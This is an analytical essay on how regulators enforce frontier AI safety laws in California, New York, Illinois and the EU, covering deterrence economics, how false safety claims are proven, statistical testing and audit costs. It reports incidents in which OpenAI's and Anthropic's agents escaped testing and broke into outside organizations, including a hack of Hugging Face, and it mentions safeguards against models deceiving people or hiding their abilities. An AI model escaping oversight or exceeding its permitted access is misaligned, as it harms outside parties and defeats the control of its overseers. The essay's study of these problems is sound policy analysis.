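**The company may be unable to pay.** Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a developer, increasing it adds no deterrence. If a developer has $200 million in total, a violation that gains it $50 million remains profitable unless the chance of a penalty is at least 25%. This matters most for companies with a frontier-scale model and little revenue. It also limits the harm-based rule for every developer, because none could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic. In these cases the authority has to rely on better detection or on preventing the release.

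**Equal penalties for small and large breaches remove the incentive to stop at the small one.** Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence. Suppose a developer has already decided to misstate its biological test results, gaining $50 million, and could gain another $30 million by skipping its cyberattack test. If the fine is $500 million for one breach or both, and the chance of paying it is 10% either way, skipping the second test does not raise the expected fine. To discourage it, the fine for both breaches must be at least $300 million higher than the fine for one, because a 10% chance of paying an extra $300 million offsets the $30 million gain.

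An authority that imposes the maximum for every minor breach cannot penalize serious ones more heavily. Penalties per violation reduce this problem, because a second breach adds a second penalty. In the EU, the Commission has to keep fines for small breaches well below the maximum and raise them for more serious or longer breaches.

**Heavy fines can also deter honest conduct.** Suppose a developer tests carefully but expects a 2% chance that an authority will wrongly find its claim false and fine it $500 million. Publishing the claim has an expected cost of $10 million. The developer could spend more on testing, which might be useful, or delay a safe model, but the cheapest response is to replace the precise claim with a vague one. The good-faith exceptions in the state laws and the EU's requirement that a violation be intentional or negligent reduce this danger if developers trust the authorities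 to apply them properly.

**Large fines can discourage self-reporting.** Suppose a developer discovers, after release, that its published result was wrong. If it reports the error, it pays a $500 million fine. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $50 million. Larger fines also make hiding more valuable. Cutting the chance of being caught from 10% to 5% saves the developer $25 million on average when the fine is $500 million, but only $50,000 when the fine is $1 million.

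The usual remedy is a large discount for companies that confess. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an authority can get violators to report themselves without materially weakening their reasons to obey. In this example, a penalty of just under $50 million for a reported violation would achieve this. The developer would do slightly better by confessing than by staying silent, but would still lose nearly all its gain from the breach. The American laws on frontier AI set no such discount.

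### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence against simple deterrence comes from day-care centers. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents often came late, so a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centers fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for coming at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine.

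Late pick-ups at the six centers rose from an average of 8 a week per center before the fine to about 16 over the 12 weeks it applied. They stayed high, at about 19, after the researchers removed it. At the four centers without a fine, late pick-ups fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini attribute the result to what the parents learned. The contract had not mentioned any consequence for lateness, so parents could imagine a serious one, such as the center refusing to keep their child. Parents inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and removing the fine didn't restore their uncertainty.

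A follow-up study, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), recorded each family's lateness at ten centers over 18 weeks. Lateness rose again under the fine, most of all among families who were already often late, and it increased further after the fine ended. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people in an online survey. In their initial results, the fine instead reduced how late people expected to be. The field studies are stronger evidence about what parents do, since the survey recorded only predictions, but the conflict is a reason not to treat the effect as a general law.

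This finding applies only partly to AI developers. The parents faced a tiny fine and certain detection, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have kept everyone punctual. A company deciding whether to release a model also has no close equivalent to the guilt a parent feels towards a tired teacher. The information effect applies better. Before SB 53, a developer that considered publishing a false result could only guess at the consequences. Now its lawyers can tell it that the maximum penalty under that act is $1 million. They would also have to warn that the total could be much larger under consumer protection law, so the developer has less certainty than the parents had.

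The day-care fine and a $1 million fine on a large AI developer are both small relative to income. The day-care fine was about 0.015% of an average Israeli's yearly salary. A $1 million fine is about 0.003% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion.

### When one fine deters many companies

Evidence from pollution control is much more favorable to fines. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which reported their own discharges every month, from 1988 to 1996. In that period, the authorities recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

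In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two thirds at mills across the state, and in the second year it was still about 27% lower. Nearly all of the effect came from mills seeing that the regulator was willing to punish violators. The fined mill improved only slightly more than other mills in the state. The statistical model accounted for differences between states, the season, the mills' past emissions, and inspectors' tendency to visit suspicious plants. A simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine showed a similar drop of 62%.

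Whether a mill was fined mattered much more than the size of the fine. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11%. This fits the deterrence formula if most mills had assumed that the regulator would never fine anyone. The first fine would then have raised their estimate of p, and even a small F was enough because exceeding a discharge limit for a month probably didn't earn them much. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, but the data included only 44 of them, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

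Frontier developers would probably learn from one another's penalties at least as quickly as paper mills do, because there are only a few of them and all of their lawyers would read the first judgment under SB 53. That judgment could persuade them that the Attorney General is serious, but the penalty for a violation would still be at most $1 million. A violation that gained a developer $50 million would be profitable even if a penalty were certain. The effect on the mills is therefore a stronger reason to bring an early case in the EU than in California.

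The mills also differed from AI developers in how regulators learned of violations. They had to report emissions in a standard form, and an employee who falsified the figures could go to prison. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. An AI developer chooses many of its own tests, and the frontier laws punish a false result only with civil penalties. A fine might therefore make developers more careful about what they write down without changing what they do.

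A fine can also help competitors. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017) examined several hundred large American manufacturers under the Clean Water Act. A penalty reduced pollution at other plants under the same state regulator, even in other industries. But it increased pollution at nearby plants in the same industry under a different regulator, probably because the penalised plant produced less and its rivals produced more. The paper roughly estimates that these increases cancelled up to 70% of the improvement at other plants within the state.

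If a penalty makes a large AI developer delay a model by a month, some customers may move to a company with weaker safety tests. Differences between American states should cause little of this movement, since the same large developers sell in California, New York and Illinois and have to obey all three laws. Customers are more likely to move to developers below the revenue threshold, or to foreign ones that state authorities can't easily reach.

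### Warnings first, or heavy fines early?

Many regulators start gently and become stricter only if a company doesn't respond. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described this approach in 1992 as an enforcement pyramid. Most cases stay at the base, where the regulator advises and persuades. Fewer reach warnings and civil penalties, and very few reach prosecution or the loss of a licence at the top. Companies cooperate at the base partly because they know the regulator can impose harsher measures.

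In *Regulatory Justice*, a review for the British government, Richard Macrory (2006) applied similar thinking to 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities. Many relied heavily on criminal prosecution and had few options between a warning and a court case. Macrory proposed new financial penalties that regulators could impose themselves, with appeals to a tribunal. Parliament based the civil sanctions in the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 largely on his review.

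Under Macrory's six principles, a sanction should aim to change the offender's behavior, remove any financial gain, and deter future breaches. It should also suit the particular offender, be proportionate to the offence and the harm, and repair the harm where appropriate. Removing the gain is too weak on its own, as the $45 million expected profit in the earlier example illustrates, so deterrence has to justify the rest of the penalty. Macrory recommended a legal maximum for the fixed penalties meant for minor breaches, but none for the variable penalties meant for more serious cases. The American frontier AI laws set a low maximum for all breaches, including serious ones.

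In *Ethics for regulators*, Hodges makes a related case for supporting ethical behavior and responding to wrongdoing proportionately. A regulator that treats every mistake as fraud will hear about fewer mistakes. This is a serious concern in AI because developers know far more about their models than any authority does.

Supporters of early fines fear that lenient enforcement at the start will lead companies to expect leniency later. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major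 incident. A Commission official said the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

The formula supports Touzet on deliberate lies. If every developer knows that its first false claim will bring only a warning, the penalty for that claim is zero and the developer keeps its $50 million. A paper mill that ignores a warning can be stopped before next month's discharge, but a dangerous model may do its damage, or make most of its money, before the regulator escalates beyond a warning. The 24 fines on paper mills also suggest that a single early fine can be a strong deterrent.

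Still, the Office can't bring a large case over every error. At the end of July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts. Heavy fines also carry political risks. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

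Penalties should depend on the kind of breach. For an unclear summary or a late document, the regulator should first give advice, then fine the company if it ignores the advice. A deliberately false test result should bring a heavy fine the first time. Macrory would probably agree, since he wanted tough sanctions for companies that intentionally disregard the law. New York's higher penalty tier instead depends on the number of violations, and even that tier is too low to matter much in a company's decision to release a model.

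### Losses other than fines

Some companies fear bad publicity or a court order more than a fine. If exposure also costs the developer R in lost business, the violation becomes unprofitable when p(F + R) exceeds G. With a $1 million fine, a 10% chance of being caught and a $50 million gain, R must be more than $499 million. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue could lose that much, since it is less than 2% of one year's sales. Journalists or outside researchers might also expose the violation when no authority does, which would raise the chance of losing business above 10%.

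But customers punish a company mainly for things that affect them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has little reason to drop it just because it might help a stranger make a weapon. Banks, governments and investors may care more, since a developer that lies about one test may lie about others. Shimshack and Ward recognise that a fine can also hurt a company through bad publicity and a damaged relationship with the regulator. Yet the formal notices in their data, which could also have embarrassed a mill, had no detectable effect without a fine. Macrory proposed letting criminal courts order a company to publicise its offence, which would make reputational damage depend less on luck.

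Taking a model off the market could be a much stronger sanction. If a model earns $10 million a day in the EU, a 50-day suspension costs its developer $500 million. The developer can't budget for a known amount because it doesn't know how long the suspension will last. The Commission can order such a withdrawal under the AI Act, but the attorneys general of California and New York would need an injunction under some other law.

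A suspension also hurts every business that has built a product on the model, so an authority will hesitate to use it for anything but a serious danger. Because developers know this, a large fine is a more credible threat than suspension for a false claim about a model that turns out to be fairly safe.

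## How does a regulator prove that a claim is false?

To penalize the false claim about biological weapons, an authority needs evidence that is mostly stored on the developer's own computers, and it has to show that a bad test result wasn't just due to chance. How much it must prove depends on which law it uses.

### False, unsupported or broken

Under California's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements, the Attorney General must show that a statement was wrong, or gave a wrong impression, on a point that matters. A true statement can still mislead. For example, if a developer writes that no tester obtained a full recipe for a pathogen but leaves out that each tester had only 20 minutes, readers will think the model is safer than the test showed.

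SB 53 doesn't define "materially". Courts in other fields usually ask whether a fact would have influenced a reasonable person's decision. A wrong decimal place probably wouldn't be material, but reporting a result on the wrong side of the developer's own danger threshold would. The case may then depend on the exception for honest and reasonable statements. Courts often make the party that relies on an exception prove it, but SB 53 doesn't specify who has that burden.

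Consumer protection law offers a different route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Since 1984, its written policy has also required a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends on the kind of claim, the cost of testing it and the harm if it is wrong, among other factors.

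Suppose the developer asked its model only 20 questions before publishing the claim about biological weapons. An expert later asks 5,000 and finds that the model is below the danger threshold. The claim was true, so it would be hard to call it false under SB 53. The FTC could still call it deceptive, because the developer had no good evidence when it made the claim. The agency can demand the developer's test records and ask an expert whether the testing was good enough, without having to measure how dangerous the model is.

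In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, and that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. Workado settled. The final order bars it from making accuracy claims unless it already has reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for several years.

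Workado paid nothing, and the FTC usually can't seek a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim, although a company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC's approach also suits advertising better than safety documents. Few customers choose a chatbot because of the biological weapons section of its model card, so a developer could argue that an error there didn't matter to them. The FTC could respond that it presumes express claims and safety claims are material, but the people most at risk from a biological weapon may never have been customers.

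California's Attorney General can similarly demand the evidence behind factual claims in advertising, but a private plaintiff there has to prove that the claim is false, as a state appeals court held in 2003.

To prove that a developer broke a promise in its framework, the authority has to show what the developer promised, that the promise applied, and that the developer didn't keep it. How dangerous the model actually is is irrelevant. If the developer promised a specific test, server logs showing that nobody ran it could settle the case, but few promises are that precise.

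### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned the conditions attached to one promise. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity. It was the first model to be treated this way under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

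According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had promised special safeguards to stop models at that risk level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

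The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI didn't find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI might also argue that its promise covered only models that actually reach the High threshold, and not a model it treated as High as a precaution. The company wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. If a judge accepted this argument, a developer could take credit for caution without taking on the duties that come with it.

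The most useful evidence would probably be internal. If OpenAI's staff had planned to add the safeguards and dropped them to meet a launch date, the argument about ambiguity would look like an excuse. If they had always read the sentence as OpenAI now reads it, the case against the company would be weak. The clarification doesn't settle much either way, and a new interpretation in a model's safety report is a poor substitute for formally amending the framework.

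California's Attorney General has not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The lack of an announced case is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI broke the law.

A similar dispute began in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved appeared to meet the framework's "Critical" cybersecurity criteria, the level at which OpenAI must add further safeguards before it continues development. This dispute was also about whether a condition in the framework had been met, and OpenAI had most of the evidence.

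### Does punishing broken promises reward weaker ones?

Vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. If a developer promises "appropriate" biological testing, the Attorney General has to find an expert to say that the tests weren't appropriate, and the developer will find one who disagrees. Judges sometimes read an unclear document against the company that wrote it, but they also hesitate to penalize someone who had no clear warning of what the rule required. That hesitation would benefit the developer even though it wrote the vague promise itself.

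This leads to the objection that the frontier laws encourage developers to promise less. A developer that promises ten strict tests and completes nine has broken the law, while one that promises three and completes them all has not, even though the first did more testing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a related point to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since each developer chooses its own plan.

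The objection is right that fines discourage strict promises, but the amounts are small in the United States. If a strict promise carries a 5% chance of an accidental breach, its expected cost at California's $1 million maximum is $50,000. A large developer could easily earn that back from a single business customer that values the promise. Embarrassment is probably the bigger deterrent, since a headline about breaking the law is worse than one about missing an internal target. The possible fines are much larger in the EU, but developers can't avoid their duties there by promising less.

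Legislators can reduce the problem by setting some of the promises in law. For example, they could require a biological test before every major release and let developers choose only the method. Developers would lose some flexibility, and a test written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. A less restrictive rule could require developers to state, for each commitment, what event triggers it and what record will show that it was kept. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to decide before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex whether autonomy was part of the trigger.

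### Ten failures in 500 trials

When a claim includes a number, a regulator can test it directly. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives dangerous biological help in at most 1% of attempts. An outside expert makes 500 attempts and gets dangerous help 10 times, a rate of 2%.

If the true rate were exactly 1%, the expert would expect 5 failures, but luck could produce more or fewer. The chance of at least 10 is one minus the combined chance of 0 to 9:

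P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ C(500, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(500−k), for k from 0 to 9, ≈ 3.1%.

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 500 attempts fail. If the true rate were below 1%, this many failures would be even less likely. The result is therefore evidence against the claim, but it is not conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well) runs from just under 1% to about 3.6%.

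The 3% is the chance of a result this bad if the claim is true, not the chance that the claim is true given a result this bad. Imagine that 100 developers make this claim, that 90 of their models fail exactly 1% of the time, and that the other 10 fail 2% of the time. If the expert tests all 100 models, about 3 of the 90 that meet the claim will fail at least 10 times through bad luck, and so will about 5 of the 10 that don't meet it. Over a third of the roughly 8 developers with bad results will therefore have made true claims.

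In an ordinary American civil case, the authority has to show that its account is more likely true than not. In this example, 10 failures would just about meet that standard. But if only 2 of the 100 claims had been false, a developer with 10 failures would probably still be telling the truth. The authority therefore needs other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account or a second test.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and a developer's lawyers would check that assumption first. Suppose the expert took 50 questions and worded each in 10 ways, and that the model always treats all 10 versions alike. One question that the model fails would then produce all 10 failures. If the model has a 1% chance of failing each question, the chance that it fails at least one of the 50 is about 40%, so the same 10 failures would prove almost nothing.

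A false claim is not proof that the developer was dishonest. If the developer had seen only 4 failures in 500 careful attempts of its own, the good-faith exception would probably protect it. The developer would have more trouble defending the claim after repeating it with knowledge of the expert's result.

The questions and the pass mark should be fixed before testing, because either side could otherwise choose them afterwards to get the result it wants. An authority that ran 20 separate tests of 500 attempts each on models with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 47% chance of seeing 10 or more failures in at least one test. A developer whose model fails 2% of the time has only a 6.5% chance of seeing 5 or fewer failures in 500 attempts, but if it runs ten such tests and publishes the best one, its chance rises to about 49%.

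The pass mark involves a compromise between accusing honest developers and missing false claims:

| Claim fails the test at | Chance of wrongly failing a model with a 1% failure rate | Chance of catching a model with a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more failures in 500 | 13% | 78% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 54% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 30% |

Before anyone runs the test, the authority should set the questions, the number of attempts, what counts as a failure and how many failures are allowed. Otherwise, an expert who saw 10 failures could set the limit at 8 to condemn the developer or at 12 to clear it. The authority should also keep the questions secret from the developer, so that it cannot train the model to refuse only those questions.

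More attempts make the authority less likely to fail a compliant model or pass a non-compliant one. With 2,000 attempts and a limit of 30 failures, it would wrongly fail about 2% of models with a 1% failure rate and catch more than 95% of those with a 2% rate. The extra attempts may be cheap when the test is automated, but not when specialists have to judge whether each answer would really help someone make a weapon.

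### The EU procedure

An authority can run such a test properly only if it has enough access to the model. The AI Office has much stronger powers to get that access than any American state. A case usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

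The Office can also invite the provider to a structured dialogue, meaning formal talks about matters such as its internal tests and safeguards. The Act allows these talks even before a request for information. They can save both sides time. An engineer can explain in an hour why two test results differ, which might take a month by letter.

If the documents don't settle whether the provider complies, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets its evaluators ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. Their access can include everything the provider's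 own employees can access.

The type of access matters for testing the claim about biological weapons. An ordinary customer who asks a dangerous question may get a refusal from a filter outside the model, and learn little about the information the model could provide. An evaluator with the weights can test the model without the filter, or retrain it to stop refusing. The decision requesting access has to specify the technical means and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider can't satisfy the request with a connection too slow for thousands of attempts.

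The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the questions as they arrived and patch the model before the evaluators had finished. But the developer then has no record of its own with which to dispute the result, so the evaluators need to keep a good one.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, which is probably wise, because few people can test a frontier model for biological risks and many of them have worked for a developer. Each expert declares their interests, and the provider can object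 to the choice, giving reasons.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. It can act on a breach that appears likely at first sight, and could keep a model off the market. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it contains no separate power to issue interim orders. A developer that lost a major launch because of an interim order would probably challenge the order's legal basis.

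Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, but evidence in annexes doesn't count towards the limit, so a provider could attach a complete set of new test results. Three weeks is a short time to repeat a difficult biological test, though the provider can ask for an extension.

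The provider also gets every document that the Commission cites in its findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file but may not show it to the provider's employees. An outside expert can therefore check the evaluators' calculations even when the provider's engineers can't.

The Commission then adopts a decision, with or without a fine, and the provider has two months to challenge it in the EU's General Court. The judges can fully review the amount of a fine, but EU courts usually give the Commission some latitude on technical matters. A good record of how the evaluators chose their questions and pass mark would therefore matter a lot on appeal.

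The Commission has five years to fine a developer, which leaves ample time for all this. A request for information, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, and the period pauses while a court considers the case. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

The procedure may still be too slow to keep up with new models. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against the social network X in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025. A developer could release several generations of models in two years. A fine would punish the false claim, but few people might be using the model it described by then.

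### What a state attorney general can demand

State attorneys general rely mainly on subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, answer questions or testify. In California, the Attorney General can issue one during an investigation, before suing. If the company gives an incomplete answer, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. SB 53 gives the office no express right to the model's weights or to the level of access that employees have.

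A subpoena works well for proving that a developer broke a promise, because emails, test logs and launch checklists can show that a team skipped a test. It works less well for proving that a reported result is false, because the logs record only the tests that the developer chose to run. If the developer asked its model only easy questions, the Attorney General will receive complete and accurate logs that don't show how the model handles harder ones.

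The office can hire an expert to test the public version of the model, as an ordinary customer would. But the expert would have to get past the filters, and the developer could see the questions and close the account. Once the state has sued, California's rules on pre-trial disclosure let it ask to inspect and test the developer's property and electronic data, which might well include the model. The developer would resist, and a judge would decide how much access was fair. The Commission can get the same access before it has accused the developer of anything.

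Governor Hochul has launched a center at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and review safety frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers. The center's findings could give New York's Attorney General a reason to investigate, but she would still have to prove the case in court.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows the limits of a subpoena. After the attack on Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving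 blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's answers were of some use, since Bonta also writes that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has decided who is right, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

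### The enforcement record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to impose fines. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Ignoring a request is a ground for a fine, even though the requests' title makes them sound optional.

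According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Enforcing the second set takes little technical skill, because anyone can check whether a summary exists. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

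In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into outside organizations over the summer. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August safety requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing the same letters.

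Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts the testing of models that are not yet on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the rules do apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. The Commission's case might be helped by the fact that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but nobody at OpenAI intended such a test. Claims about models already on the market would be a safer subject for a first fine.

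The Commission has not publicly announced a model evaluation, preliminary findings or a fine under these powers. A request for information puts the developer's answers on record for any later case, but, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out, it doesn't mean that the Commission has found a breach.

American states have gone further, but mostly under older laws. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had sued the company in June over ChatGPT's risks to the public. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer protection law (PPC Land, 2026). At least eight states have sued over harm from the chatbot.

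California's November suit comes closest to a case about a compliance claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped. These allegations resemble both a false statement and a broken promise under SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead.

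There are good reasons to prefer the older laws to SB 53. The attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is probably because the act counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The older laws also allow remedies beyond a penalty. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct. Giving up those profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million.

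OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, because a company can describe a problem honestly even if competitors share it.

New York has no enforcement record under the RAISE Act yet, since the law doesn't apply until January. The Attorney General's new enforcement unit will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to Crowell & Moring. In September the office urged people who work in AI to report dangerous or possibly illegal conduct, as Legal 500 noted. If an authority can't demand a model's weights, its best source of evidence may be an employee who saw the original test results.

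## Who pays for the tests?

Retesting the claim about biological weapons costs money even if the claim turns out to be true. An authority with a small budget may therefore not test a doubtful claim, and a small developer may struggle to pay for a test that a large one could easily afford. The European and American laws divide the cost in several ways, and some developers will have to pay in more than one of these ways.

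### What a test costs

Automated tests can be cheap. In 2025 the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models, less than $2 a run. Expert judgment costs more. If a specialist charges $200 an hour and needs 15 minutes to decide whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, judging 500 answers costs $25,000 and judging 2,000 costs $100,000.

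One of the few published figures for outside work on a frontier model comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the summer of 2026, two of its staff and a contractor studied how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 of API credits (credit for using a model through its programming interface), which OpenAI supplied free. They left much of the reading to AI agents because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine.

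METR was investigating an incident, so its bill is a poor guide to the price of a routine biological test. The $400,000 also covers only the credits. It excludes pay for the three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI and additional time on analysis and writing. It also excludes the time OpenAI staff spent collecting data and answering the researchers' questions.

Financial auditing is the nearest comparison for a full safety audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes $10 million to $50 million as roughly in line with the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. A safety audit could cost much less, since a financial auditor must check accounts from every part of a company's business.

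Public testing institutes are more expensive to run. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024. Both institutes also do research, so dividing their budgets by the number of models they test would overstate the price of a test.

### The developer pays an auditor it hires

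From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York do not require such audits.

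The developer pays the auditor directly. The Illinois act forbids the developer from making the payment, or its amount, depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor therefore can't own shares in the developer. But it can apparently earn most of its income from that developer, because the act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

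The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

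A compliance audit might not include a new test. The auditor could confirm, without querying the model, that the biological test took place and that the published summary matches the results. The act requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, so it should be able to repeat a test. But if the auditor has agreed to a fixed fee, each extra test reduces its profit.

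The developer pays for the whole audit whether it passes or fails. The state pays almost nothing, so the audit goes ahead every year even if officials have no money and no suspicions. This is an advantage over waiting for an authority to find the funds. However, if the Attorney General doubts the auditor's conclusions, the office still has to find money for its own test.

Companies below the revenue threshold don't need an audit. For a developer just above it, a $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of yearly revenue, compared with less than 0.01% for a developer that takes in $30 billion. Nobody knows the real price yet, because no developer has had to buy one of these audits.

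The penalty for skipping the audit may also be too low. It is at most $1 million for a first violation, so a developer facing a $2 million audit could save money by skipping it. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, which makes skipping the audit less attractive in the second year, but only if the Attorney General sues and the court imposes a penalty near the maximum.

### The developer pays a fee for its own assessment

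In the EU, some developers have to pay for an outside assessment before they can sell a product. The Digital Omnibus added a rule on these fees for high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body. The developer pays that body directly, even though it acts on the Commission's behalf.

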